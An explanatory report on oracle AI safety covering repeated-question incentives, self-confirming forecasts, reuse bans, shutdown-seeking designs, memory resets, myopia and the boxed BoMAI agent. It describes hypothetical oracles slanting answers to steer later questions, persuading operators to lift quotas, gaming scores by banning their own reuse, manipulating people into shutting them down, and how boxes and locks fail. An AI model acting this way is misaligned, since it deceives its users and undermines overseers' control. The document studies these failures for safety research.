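# Self-restricting oracles: can a powerful advisory AI forbid its own reuse and leave its future questions alone?

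## What it means for an oracle to restrict itself

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Bostrom contrasts oracles with genies, which carry out commands, and with sovereigns, which pursue goals without waiting for orders. If someone asked for a cheaper battery, a genie would build one, while an oracle would describe one and leave a person to decide what to do with the description. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, counts generative models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as types of oracle. A language model fits the definition if it only returns text, but not if it can also send email or run code.

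An oracle is appealing because a person stands between its answer and any action. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from the worry that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to flawed goals, a problem that had proved harder than expected to solve in general. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong's follow-up paper, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), goes further, calling oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", and locates the remaining danger in the people who use them, who can fall into traps, give way to social engineering, or come to depend on the oracle.

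An older objection is that the machine itself is also dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, as LessWrong summarises him, argued that any system that reliably finds the correct answer among many incorrect ones is optimising for something, and that more computing power would help it do so. An oracle might therefore turn the matter outside its box into computers. This follows only if the oracle also searches over ways to rebuild its surroundings, and a system can search over beliefs without doing that.

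Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that premise in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Their oracle maximises reward, and at least one of its possible outputs eventually leads to its release and to the highest reward available. Any intelligent oracle in that position picks that output. Even a perfect box does not prevent this, because the oracle escapes by means of its answer.

An oracle's answers affect whether people consult it again and what they ask when they do. Two different restraints concern these effects. A reuse ban is any rule, mechanism or advice that ends or limits further consultation, such as a charter that allows ten questions or an oracle's own recommendation that people stop using it. The other restraint is to avoid question steering, which is an answer's effect on who asks what next. No useful oracle could avoid it entirely, since an engineer who learns that a bridge is unsafe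 will stop asking what colour to paint it. Most proposals therefore have a narrower aim, an oracle with no incentive to steer, meaning that nothing in its objective favours an answer for its effect on later questions. The two restraints may conflict, because an oracle that persuades people never to consult it again has steered their later questions about as thoroughly as an answer can.

### A model of repeated questions

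The incentive is easiest to see in a small model. Let *h* be the record of all questions and answers so far. The questioner picks the next question on the basis of *h*, the oracle answers, and a scorer rewards the answer for accuracy. Question and answer then join the record, and the next round begins. The oracle's objective is the sum

r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current answer, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At g = 0 only the current answer matters; near 1, a reward ten rounds away counts almost as much as one today.

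Suppose a finance ministry asks an oracle about next year's growth. An honest answer mentions that growth depends on whether one large bank survives. It scores 1, but the ministry then asks about the bank, a hard question on which the oracle expects to score only 0.5. A slanted answer leaves out the bank. It is slightly less accurate and scores 0.9, but the ministry then asks about next month's inflation, an easy question on which the oracle expects to score 1. If the oracle weights the second score by g, its expected total is 1 + 0.5g for the honest answer and 0.9 + g for the slanted one. The slanted answer has the higher total when g exceeds 0.2. At g = 0.9, the totals are 1.45 for the honest answer and 1.8 for the slanted one.

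The threshold is the oracle's immediate loss from slanting its answer divided by its gain on the next question. If the loss is 0.01 instead of 0.1, slanting is worthwhile from g = 0.02 upwards. A skilled oracle can move its questioner with a smaller departure from the truth, so it needs far less concern for the future before steering becomes worthwhile. The threshold also falls, from 0.2 to about 0.17, if one slanted answer keeps the ministry on easy questions in every later round and an honest one keeps it on hard ones. At g = 0, a slant that involves no immediate loss ties with the honest answer, so the objective gives the oracle no reason either to steer or to avoid steering.

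### Why hard questions pay less

The example takes for granted that an honest answer to a hard question earns less. This follows from common ways of scoring forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a reward for predictions whose expected value is highest when the predictor reports its true expectation. The usual instance is the squared-error score, −(F − o)², where F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's output. Its expected value splits into two parts:

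−(variance of F) − (o − expected value of F)²

If the output has no influence on F, the oracle cannot change the variance, so it does best by reporting the expected value, which makes the other part of its average squared error zero. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 10, reporting 5 gives an average squared error of 25, while reporting 8 gives 34.

Under this rule, answering honestly is thus the oracle's best strategy on any one question. But even a perfect forecaster loses 25 on this quantity and nothing on a quantity certain to be 5, so an oracle whose squared-error scores add up over many rounds gains whenever its questioner moves to more predictable subjects.

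Changing the formula does not necessarily fix this. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a family of proper scoring rules, one of which is the squared-error score with F² added. They note that the oracle has no influence over the F² term, which is true when the question is fixed. Under this version, the expected reward for an honest answer is the square of the quantity's expected value, so the two quantities above give the same expected reward, and a quantity certain to be 100 gives 400 times as much as either. An oracle that could influence its next question would now gain from being asked about large numbers. The oracle's best answer to a given question is the same under both versions, but which questions it would prefer depends on the version used.

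Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built about the simplest predictor with such an incentive. At each step it forecasts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But whenever its forecast for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number has no variance at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the error from the first number at the next step. If the first number's variance is 1, this is worthwhile once g exceeds 0.25, by the same arithmetic as for the ministry.

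### Three routes to the next question

An answer can steer later questions because the system selected it for that effect, as in the ministry example. This requires more than a reward for steering. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present, because some behaviour would raise performance, and one that a given learning algorithm would respond to. Ordinary training, which adjusts the predictor in small steps to reduce its current error, almost never led their predictor to make the trade. This is mildly reassuring, but their predictor consisted of two adjustable numbers and had no model of anything, including the people who might question it. The result is therefore weak evidence about an oracle that could work out how its answers affect its readers.

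An oracle can also steer its users' later questions without planning to. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) offers a present-day example, though it uses the word "oracle" to describe people's reliance on chatbots for subjective personal questions. The study drew on 11,273 conversations from a three-week experiment in which 1,015 Americans talked regularly with a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or one that did neither. The rate of such questions was 5.4% with the affirming chatbot, 5.5% with the contradicting one, and 4.4% with the balanced one. The differences are about one percentage point, and curiously, opposite biases had nearly the same effect. Still, the experimenters assigned the chatbots, so the manner of the answers plausibly changed what people asked.

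Removing the incentive to steer would leave side effects like this in place. Krueger and colleagues point out in a footnote that a system can lack an incentive to change people's preferences without having an incentive to preserve them. They think simply lacking the incentive to change them is often preferable, because good arguments and evidence ought to change people's minds. The same applies to questions, because an oracle with a reason to keep its questioner's interests fixed would have a reason to withhold anything surprising.

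The remaining route is a selection loop, a process outside the oracle that keeps some systems and discards others based on their results over many questions. For example, a company might test several versions of an assistant and keep the one whose customers return most often. No version needs to represent the future. If one happens to answer in a way that brings people back, the company keeps it, and its successors tend to answer the same way.

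Krueger and colleagues tested this with a learner that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1, so cooperation is better only if g exceeds 0.5. With g set to 0, the learner correctly defected under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their training settings. With large populations, learners often cooperated, even though g was still 0 for each learner. Population-based training also led the two-number predictor to make worse forecasts now in exchange for smaller errors later.

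A simulated news recommender in the same paper is closer to an oracle with an audience. Each article it showed increased a user's interest in similar articles and also affected how likely that type of user was to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests and the make-up of its audience shifted faster. Typically only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak systems cannot exploit the opportunity. The researchers acknowledge that they built the shifts into the simulation, so the experiment does not measure how strong the effect is in any real service. It does show that adding a selection step around the learner can change the audience even if the reward stays the same.

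### Episodes and self-confirming answers

Designers who want g to be zero in practice usually work with episodes. An episode is the period over which one reward is computed, and nothing after it counts for the system. If each episode contains a single question, the reward for the next question falls outside it and gives the oracle no incentive to slant its current answer. Such a system is called myopic. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this condition crucial for one of their designs, which limits the oracle to a list of harmless answers, because an oracle rewarded across questions might give a series of individually safe outputs that are dangerous in combination. The obvious way to enforce the condition is to reset the oracle between questions.

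An episode, though, lasts until the scorer has computed the reward. If an oracle forecasts a company's profit in three months, the scorer can't compute the reward until then, and in the meantime people read the forecast and act on it. This makes possible a self-confirming answer, a prediction that comes true because people believe it. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and colleagues (2019) show that the standard arrangement gives even a question-answering system designed without long-term goals both the incentive and the ability to influence the world.

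In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit after a forecast is published equals 70% of what it would have been with no published forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose the company would have made 6 with no forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6, investors and customers respond, the profit is 7.8, and the forecast is wrong. If it forecasts 10.5, the profit is 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, and the forecast is exactly right. Under a squared-error rule, the oracle would therefore score better by forecasting 10.5. The guarantee behind proper scoring rules no longer holds, because it assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

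Once the output has influence, it can affect both parts of the squared-error score. The oracle can gain by predicting a number that comes true because it was published. If several numbers would come true this way, the oracle gains most from the one that leaves the outcome least uncertain. The plot of the *Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a forecasting system built for accuracy, depends on this. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* lists self-fulfilling prophecy and a nudge towards a more predictable world among the story's themes.

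Self-confirmation and question steering are separate effects, although one forecast can produce both. The forecast of 10.5 changes the company's profit. If it also attracts investors who then ask the oracle only about that company, it changes the next question too. Self-confirmation does not require a clever oracle. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who observe that a poor credit score raises the cost of borrowing and so makes the insolvency it predicts more likely.

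*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a 2025 conference paper, presents simple procedures that produce valid forecasts of social events, however the forecasts affect the outcomes. Its author also asks what makes a prediction valuable if predictions shape the outcomes they describe. A valid forecast can still be bad for the person it describes, such as the borrower with the poor score.

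## An oracle that forbids its own reuse

If an oracle's answers can influence the next question, the bluntest remedy is to allow only one question. The finance ministry asks about growth once and never consults the oracle again, so a slanted answer can't lead to an easier question. This restriction makes the oracle much less useful, because people who consult an expert usually need to follow up. It also works only if something reliably prevents a second consultation.

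### Forms of reuse ban

The weakest way for an oracle to forbid its own reuse is to end its answer with a warning not to consult it again. The machine is unchanged, so anyone who missed the warning or doubts it can ask another question. A built-in refusal removes that choice, because the program answers once and then returns only an error message. However, this depends on a record of having answered, so a fresh installation without that record would answer again.

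A timed shutdown limits how long an oracle can be used, not how many questions it can be asked. A person might ask twenty questions in an hour, but a program that submits a thousand a second would ask 3.6 million, so a deadline limits the number of questions only if something else limits their rate. Designers could also limit the time the oracle spends on each answer, which would restrict the planning that can go into one reply but leave the number of replies unlimited. Either limit needs a clock that the oracle can't adjust. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls an oracle that can freely redefine its own chronology a security risk, partly because so many human definitions depend on time.

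An outside lock doesn't rely on the oracle. A separate program might count questions and cut the connection after the tenth, or the operator might delete the software. The same paper supports "dumb" precautions of this type because an oracle might hack a very advanced electronic lock but, without limbs, could not kick down a wall. Deletion is harder to reverse than a quota, unless a forgotten backup exists. People might not keep to either, especially once an economy depends on the oracle.

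An oracle's own goal can also be to end its use. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. People would block the shutdown and then allow it in exchange for useful work. An oracle of this type would answer ten questions because the operator had promised to switch it off after the tenth.

### Which objectives favour a ban

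An oracle that tells people to stop using it may be giving good advice, or it may be saying what its reward favors. The derivation below is original to this report. It extends the model of repeated questions and cites parallel published results.

In the first case, the oracle's reward is summed over questions, and it earns nothing after consultation ends. If it expects a positive reward for each later answer, every further question adds to the total, even a hard one worth 0.5, so the oracle never gains by stopping.

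In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general result of this kind for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions. For a reward-maximiser, they show, this is equivalent to permanently entering a state with zero reward. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

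This matters for oracles because a common scoring rule, the squared-error score −(F − o)², is never positive. For the quantity equally likely to be 0 or 10, the honest forecast of 5 has an expected score of −25. Ten more questions like it would lower the oracle's expected total by 250, while a ban would leave it unchanged. The other version of the rule adds F², the square of the quantity, which is 0 or 100 and so averages 50. The same forecast then has an expected score of −25 + 50 = 25, and ten more questions would add 250. When scores are summed over questions, the oracle therefore does best with an immediate ban under the first version and unlimited use under the second.

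Both versions reward the same answer to each question, so a designer could choose between them without realising that the choice affects reuse. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour. Martin and colleagues explain that it does here because the value of death stays fixed at zero while all other values shift. They suggest that the range of rewards controls the agent's tendency to preserve itself.

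The incentive to obtain a ban can also be strong enough to distort the current answer. Suppose later rewards count in full and forecasting 20 instead of 5 would alarm people so much that they never used the oracle again. The false forecast adds 225 to the expected squared error now but avoids a loss of 250 later, so an oracle maximising total reward would give it.

A reward for one answer has neither effect. With g at 0, the oracle is indifferent to a ban. If the oracle still warns against reuse in its answer, the cause is something else, perhaps its training examples or a scorer who likes modest answers.

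Average accuracy is the most interesting case. Suppose an oracle has answered nine questions, all correctly, and has a 60% chance of answering the tenth. Its average is now 1. If it takes the tenth question, its expected average is (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96, so it does better by stopping. More generally, if *A* is the average after *n* answers and *p* is the chance of getting the next one right, one more question changes the expected average by

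(*p* − *A*)/(*n* + 1)

A single extra question therefore helps only if the oracle's chance of getting it right is higher than its accuracy so far. If its record is perfect, no further question can help, and any question it might get wrong hurts.

Mathematicians have studied the same problem as a coin game. *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and still Open, Question* (Medina and Zeilberger, 2009) describes a version in which a player repeatedly tosses a fair coin, can stop at any time, and receives the proportion of heads so far. The player should stop if the first toss is heads, since the proportion can't exceed 1, and continue if it is tails, since stopping would yield nothing. *On the Sn/n-Problem* (2019) traces the game to Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins, who introduced it in 1965 and showed that an optimal time to stop exists, although finding that time is harder.

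After a tail and two heads, for example, the proportion of heads is about 0.667. Medina and Zeilberger computed that continuing has an expected value above 0.6693, so tossing again is better than stopping, contrary to an earlier analysis. One more toss would lower the expected proportion to 0.625, but the player can keep tossing and stop after a lucky run. An oracle with a few errors on its record could likewise accept a question that is likely to lower its average, if it expects to be able to impose a ban at a better moment.

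An oracle scored on its average has the most reason to forbid further use after a run of successes and a strong reason to continue after an early failure. Its users would rather do the opposite and keep a reliable oracle but drop an unreliable one. They may also mistake the strategic ban for humility. If a ministry receives nine correct answers and then a warning not to rely on the oracle further, it can't tell from the warning alone that the oracle is protecting its score.

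### A ban is also a form of steering

The two restraints conflict because advising against reuse is itself question steering, whatever the motive. An oracle has a motive to ban later questions only if its objective extends beyond the current answer, and that same objective may also favour slanting answers to get easier questions. An unprompted ban is therefore a reason to examine how the designers set up the reward.

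The ministry can get around part of this by asking whether further consultation would be wise. An oracle rewarded for one accurate answer has the same reason to answer this question well as any other. But the answer is hard to score. Suppose the oracle predicts that five more consultations would lead to a financial crisis, and the ministry believes it. The consultations never take place, so the scorer has no outcome to compare with the prediction. A human judge could score the argument instead, but then the oracle is rewarded for whatever convinces the judge.

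*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that an objective balanced to give stopping and continuing equal value would stay balanced. Its three theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even if they must give up other things they value. Another version of the abstract adds that more patient agents will give up more. In the repeated-question model, a patient agent has a high g.

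Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls exact indifference a knife edge. An agent's preferences are complete if, roughly, it can rank any two outcomes or value them exactly equally. If such an agent is indifferent between a shorter and a longer life, a small improvement to the longer life makes it favour that one. Thornley instead proposes an agent with preferences only between lives of the same length. It chooses at random between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are, which is how he defines lacking a preference. Such an agent won't give anything up to change how long it runs.

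If length is counted in questions, Thornley's proposal would make an oracle neutral about how many questions it gets, which would remove the motive for a strategic ban. The oracle could still care about which questions it gets, so the other incentive to steer would remain. In the ministry example, the honest and slanted answers both lead to exactly one more question, but the oracle may still prefer the slanted answer because the question that follows is easier. Thornley reports that a method for training this neutrality, which gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents. That is encouraging, but those agents are much simpler than an oracle that can predict its readers.

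### Keeping the ban outside the objective

An obvious reply is to keep the ban out of the oracle's objective. The operator sets a quota of ten questions, a separate program counts them, and the reward has no term for stopping. The consultation then ends after the tenth question, whatever the oracle would gain by continuing. If the reward is the sum of the answers' scores, the quota also improves the tenth answer, because the oracle has no later score to raise by slanting it.

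However, a quota is only an upper limit, so an oracle scored on its average would still gain by persuading the ministry not to use its tenth question. The scorer can fix this by always dividing by ten. Nine correct answers and an unused question then give 0.9, against an expected 0.96 for attempting the tenth. But dividing by a fixed number makes the average equivalent to a sum, so the oracle now gains from using up the quota.

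The benefit to the tenth answer also depends on whether the oracle expects the lock to hold. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that the ministry allows an eleventh question. The expected total is then 1 + 0.5gq for the honest answer and 0.9 + gq for the slanted one. Slanting is worthwhile once gq exceeds 0.2, so at g = 0.9 a 23% chance of an extension is enough. If only the slanted answer can persuade the ministry to allow an extension, the threshold falls to 0.1, and a 12% chance is enough.

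Random cut-offs, which some designers might prefer to a fixed number, have a further weakness. Martin and colleagues prove that when an idealised learning agent survives a risk of death, its belief that no such risk exists grows relative to its belief in the truth. Only dying could correct the mistake, and the agent cannot learn after it dies. An oracle that learned in this way and had survived nine random chances of being cut off would start to underestimate the risk of the tenth.

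An outside lock therefore works best around an oracle rewarded for one answer. Such an oracle gains nothing from an extension, so the lock only has to restrain the people. But the lock can't distinguish good uses from bad ones. If the ministry uses its last question on inflation and a bank fails the next morning, the quota prevents the ministry from asking the question that matters most.

### Making shutdown the goal

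Goldstein and Robinson want the restraint to come from the system itself. They surround the shutdown goal with what they call an unfriendly environment, which keeps the system from reaching its goal too early. If designers fear that an AI will learn to hack, they can put its shutdown button in a safe locked with cryptographic codes and make the AI earn access by completing tasks. If the AI does learn to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, which alerts people that it had acquired a dangerous skill.

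Shutdown has an advantage over most other goals here. A system that aims to make a thousand paperclips can keep counting them, or make more, in case it has miscounted. Goldstein and Robinson point out that a system can't take such precautions after it has shut down. It might still take precautions beforehand, such as disabling anyone who could interfere, but Goldstein and Robinson think a reasonable attempt at shutdown would usually be more reliable than starting a fight first.

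Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, which are enclosed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with the shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. If the AI can't reach the button, it pursues a secondary goal of helping people through a restricted interface. An oracle would fit this arrangement, with answering questions as its secondary goal.

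The interface is also the weak point, because an oracle that can't leave the inner sandbox by technical means might still be able to manipulate the people who read its answers. Conitzer proposes giving any oracle with that ability an easier exit. One possibility is a set of puzzles about other people's beliefs whose solution opens the inner sandbox. Another is a public web page that triggers shutdown if anyone visits it, since an oracle capable of dangerous manipulation could surely get someone to click on a link. He accepts that designers may not get all of these judgments right.

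Conitzer's informal safety proof relies on what he presents as strong assumptions, which he uses to show how difficult a foolproof arrangement would be. Any dangerous set of abilities must exceed a weaker set that is already enough to reach the button. Developers must test a system with abilities between these two levels before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop creating stronger AI.

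A more direct difficulty is that people switch off machines that misbehave, so an oracle that wants to be shut down may misbehave on purpose. Nate Soares and colleagues raised the general worry about manipulation in 2015. In Isaac Asimov's story "All the Troubles of the World", Multivac, a computer that advises all of humanity, wants to die and guides a boy towards destroying it. An oracle without direct access to its off switch can act only through its answers, so giving an alarming answer is an obvious way to try to get shut down.

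Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that is supposed to make cute animal pictures but produces disturbing ones instead. They propose shutting it down slowly, with the operator reducing its computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. Misbehaviour then becomes a poor way for the AI to reach its goal of being shut down.

A small calculation shows when this would work. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of shutdown by a tenth, and the operator has promised to switch the oracle off after ten honest answers. Shutdown after the tenth answer is worth about 0.39 times as much as shutdown after the first. An outrageous first answer is therefore better for the oracle if it has more than a 39% chance of bringing immediate shutdown, even if failure would mean the oracle is never switched off. If outrage instead leads to shutdown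 after a delay of twenty rounds, that shutdown is worth only about 0.12 times as much as an immediate one, and honest answers are better.

The remedy depends on operators leaving a misbehaving oracle partly on. They might manage that if it produced disturbing pictures, but if it began to publish instructions for a weapon, they would want to cut the power at once, which is the result the oracle was seeking. The threat of a slow shutdown therefore becomes less believable as the answers become more harmful. Operators could reply that an oracle with almost no computing power is as harmless as one that is off, but they would have to know in advance how much computing power is safe to leave it.

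Goldstein and Robinson argue more broadly that a shutdown-seeking system fails safely, so its designers can improve the environment and try again with a new version. That is reasonable for a tripwire but self-defeating for a ban on reuse, because the shutdown becomes a step towards the next consultation. Conitzer warns that immediately restarting the system with a harder lock would make the original failsafe pointless.

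Training could make this worse. Goldstein and Robinson note that if designers reward a system each time it presses a shutdown button, it may learn to maximise the number of shutdowns. An oracle with that goal would need people to switch it on again, so it would have a reason to encourage reuse.

### Which systems count as the same oracle

Every form of ban needs a definition of what it covers. *Thinking inside the box* listed the candidates in 2012, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* repeats them: the physical oracle, any copy of its code, copies with slight modifications, code that functions similarly, and any assemblage of smaller programs that together behave as the oracle would. *Thinking inside the box* argues that the makers would have to define each of these terms rigorously before the oracle could follow a rule about itself.

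The narrow definitions are easy to evade. Someone could get around a ban on one machine by moving the software to another, or around a ban on exact copies by changing a single number in the code. A ban that also covers slight modifications has to specify how much change counts as slight. If a company retrains its oracle every month, each version may differ only slightly from the last, but after three years the oracle may have little in common with the one the ban named.

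Defining the oracle by its behaviour closes those gaps but covers too much. On questions of fact, all accurate oracles give roughly the same answers, so a ban on anything that behaves like the ministry's oracle would also apply to a competitor's oracle, built independently by people who had never heard of the ban. The ban would also miss a successor whose answers differ because they are better. Covering successors requires tracing descent, for example by checking whether developers used the old oracle's code or its answers to train the new system. An outside lock can apply such a test if the developers keep honest records, but an oracle that refuses repeat questions has no obvious way to identify its descendants.

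For an oracle whose goal is shutdown, too broad a definition of itself is also dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson suggest in a footnote that an AI that regards itself as identical with all its copies or similar versions might try to destroy the world to make sure that all of them were permanently off. An AI with a different view of identity might count splitting in two as a death, or even believe that it ceases to exist whenever it changes.

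Even with a narrow definition, the oracle might not leave other systems alone. Conitzer points out that under some theories of rational choice, an agent should treat its own decision as evidence about what similar agents will do. An AI that followed one of these theories might help other AIs shut down because its decision to help would be evidence that they would help it. He suggests defining the goal as shutdown without help from other AIs, which might be enough.

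The oracle could also create new systems before its shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson consider a shutdown-seeking AI that builds assistants to finish its task sooner, and argue that it would want those assistants to be safe for the same reasons that people want safe AI. This argument is convincing for assistants that might delay the shutdown, but less so for an assistant that becomes dangerous only afterwards, because by then the original system has achieved its only goal.

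An oracle needs no special access to do something similar, because an answer can outlast the system that gave it. Conitzer considers an AI in a sealed sandbox, whose work people may read only after they have shut it down. He warns that the AI might still have designed the work to trick them into reactivating it outside the sandbox, if it thought they might look before the shutdown. The same problem can arise without any trick. If the ministry uses its last permitted question to ask how to build a better forecaster, people could use a good answer to build a successor even after the original oracle is deleted.

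## Resetting the oracle and rewarding one answer at a time

Instead of banning reuse, the operator could let people keep asking questions but erase the oracle's memory of earlier ones. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed resetting the oracle after each answer. The operator saves a copy of the system before its first question and restores that copy after every reply. The ministry's tenth question then goes to the same system as its first, with no trace of the nine earlier exchanges.

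Resetting the oracle prevents plans that rely on memory. The oracle can't answer honestly for a year to win the ministry's trust and then use that trust for one well-timed lie, because it has no memory of how long it has been answering. It also can't learn by trial and error which phrasings alarm the minister. But it can't learn from its mistakes either, and the ministry has to explain the background again every time.

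Those explanations weaken the reset. If an official pastes last week's answer into this week's question, the oracle gets back part of the memory the operator deleted. An oracle could encourage this by ending each answer with advice to quote it in full next time.

A reset also leaves the oracle's goal unchanged. Suppose the oracle wants systems like itself to give as many correct answers as possible. It won't remember today's question tomorrow, but it can predict that an identical system will face tomorrow's. If it weights that system's score by *w*, then in the ministry example the honest answer is worth 1 + 0.5*w* and the slanted one 0.9 + *w*. Slanting is worthwhile once *w* exceeds 0.2, the same threshold as before, because the calculation doesn't depend on memory. The two systems don't need to communicate. Each can work out what an identical system would do, and can tell from the question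 it receives how far a shared plan has progressed.

An oracle that values only its present answer has no reason to make long plans, even without a reset. Resetting matters most for an oracle that values its own later scores but doesn't regard the restored copy as itself. Whether a given oracle fits this description depends on the same questions of identity that complicate a reuse ban.

### Three meanings of myopia

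People call an AI system myopic when it has no memory of earlier questions, when its reward stops at the end of the episode, or when its reasoning ignores what happens later. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

The reset oracle that values its copies has no memory, but its goal extends to later questions and it reasons about them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose reward stops at the end of the episode, although it keeps a complete record of past episodes and can predict future ones. A spelling checker that learns its user's vocabulary has a memory, and its developers may score it on a year of corrections, but it does not reason about the future.

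When a system's reward ends is a poor guide to how far ahead it reasons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that language models rewarded in training only for predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) can still produce coherent paragraphs. The ministry also wouldn't want an oracle that ignored the future altogether, since forecasting next year's growth requires reasoning about next year.

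### Short-term goals with long-term content

Designers could try to shorten the oracle's horizon with a high discount rate, which means a low *g* in the model of repeated questions. If every score lies between 0 and 1, all later rewards together are worth at most

*g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = *g*/(1 − *g*)

At *g* = 0.1, the oracle would never give up more than about 0.11 of its current score to influence later questions. At *g* = 0.01, the limit is about 0.01.

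The limit is on how much accuracy the oracle gives up, and a skilled oracle may need to give up very little. The limit also disappears if scores have no upper bound. Under the scoring rule that favours large numbers, a question about a quantity certain to be 100 earns 10,000, so even at *g* = 0.01 the prospect of that question adds 100 to the value of today's answer. A fixed cut-off is stricter because, as Farquhar and colleagues observe, it guarantees that rewards beyond it have no influence, whereas discounting makes their influence fade smoothly.

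Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom objected in 2012 that, even with a perfect cut-off, an oracle's short-term goal could be to behave as if it had a long-term goal X. Such an oracle gets its full reward today for giving the answer that a system with goal X would give. If a slanted answer serves X best, the oracle gives that answer, even though it places no value on anything that happens tomorrow.

Ordinary training might produce a similar goal, even though this one sounds contrived. If developers reward a model for predicting what an ambitious adviser would write next, the model is rewarded one word at a time but still produces text that serves the adviser's ambitions. A judge who scores each answer by how much it contributes to a ten-year plan would have much the same effect. Designers therefore have to check both what the score measures and when scoring stops.

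### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen and colleagues tie the end of their agent's reward to the opening of a door. The agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside world, and the proposed room would block every known route by which information could leave. To get out, the operator presses a button. The episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

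The agent chooses its text to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximise, so power outside the room is useless to it. This reasoning doesn't require the agent to forget anything, so the agent can learn from every past episode, which Ord's oracle cannot do.

A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes. The agent is more likely to consult the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the probability of a consultation falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect the agent to do far better, but call this speculation.

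The agent counts no reward after the episode ends, so it has no reason to influence what the next operator asks. Within an episode, however, it adds up all remaining rewards without discounting them. If the ministry asks both of its questions in one sitting, the honest answer leads to an expected total of 1.5 and the slanted one to 1.9. The agent also loses reward if the operator leaves early, so it has a reason to keep the conversation going until the time limit. Allowing only one question per episode would remove both incentives, but it would also rule out the follow-up questions that make a conversation useful.

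The operator has to give the reward before the door opens, so they must judge a growth forecast by how convincing it seems rather than against next year's figures. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to convince, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They suggest that operators who discover a faulty solution should ask, in a later episode, for the best argument against the next proposal, to become better judges. They don't consider deception of the operator a dangerous failure, because people can keep adjusting the system until it works. That seems right for a proof, which others can check before anyone relies on it. But bad advice about a failing bank could do serious harm on its first use, even if the agent had no interest in the bank.

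### What the safety theorem requires

The argument so far assumes that the agent understands its situation. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that predicts very well could still be wrong about what its reward is. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two beliefs fit the evidence equally well. An agent with the second belief might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

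Past data can't distinguish between the two beliefs, so the researchers build a preference into the agent's starting assumptions. Each of its candidate models of the world is a small computer program that can use unlimited memory to compute what happens between episodes, but only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, to compute what happens during one. The model's initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with 1/1,024 of its probability, other things being equal. A model that tracks how the outside world develops during an episode should need more cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens, because the second model can leave that work for later.

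Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if an episode's rewards in that model do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their safety theorem states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent's candidate models include the true one, which requires a set of models so large that they call the algorithm "not remotely tractable". They also assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. As evidence for the memory assumption, they report that memory use increased with the size of the environment among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of simple tasks. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory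 to model, but it is far from a test of the assumption.

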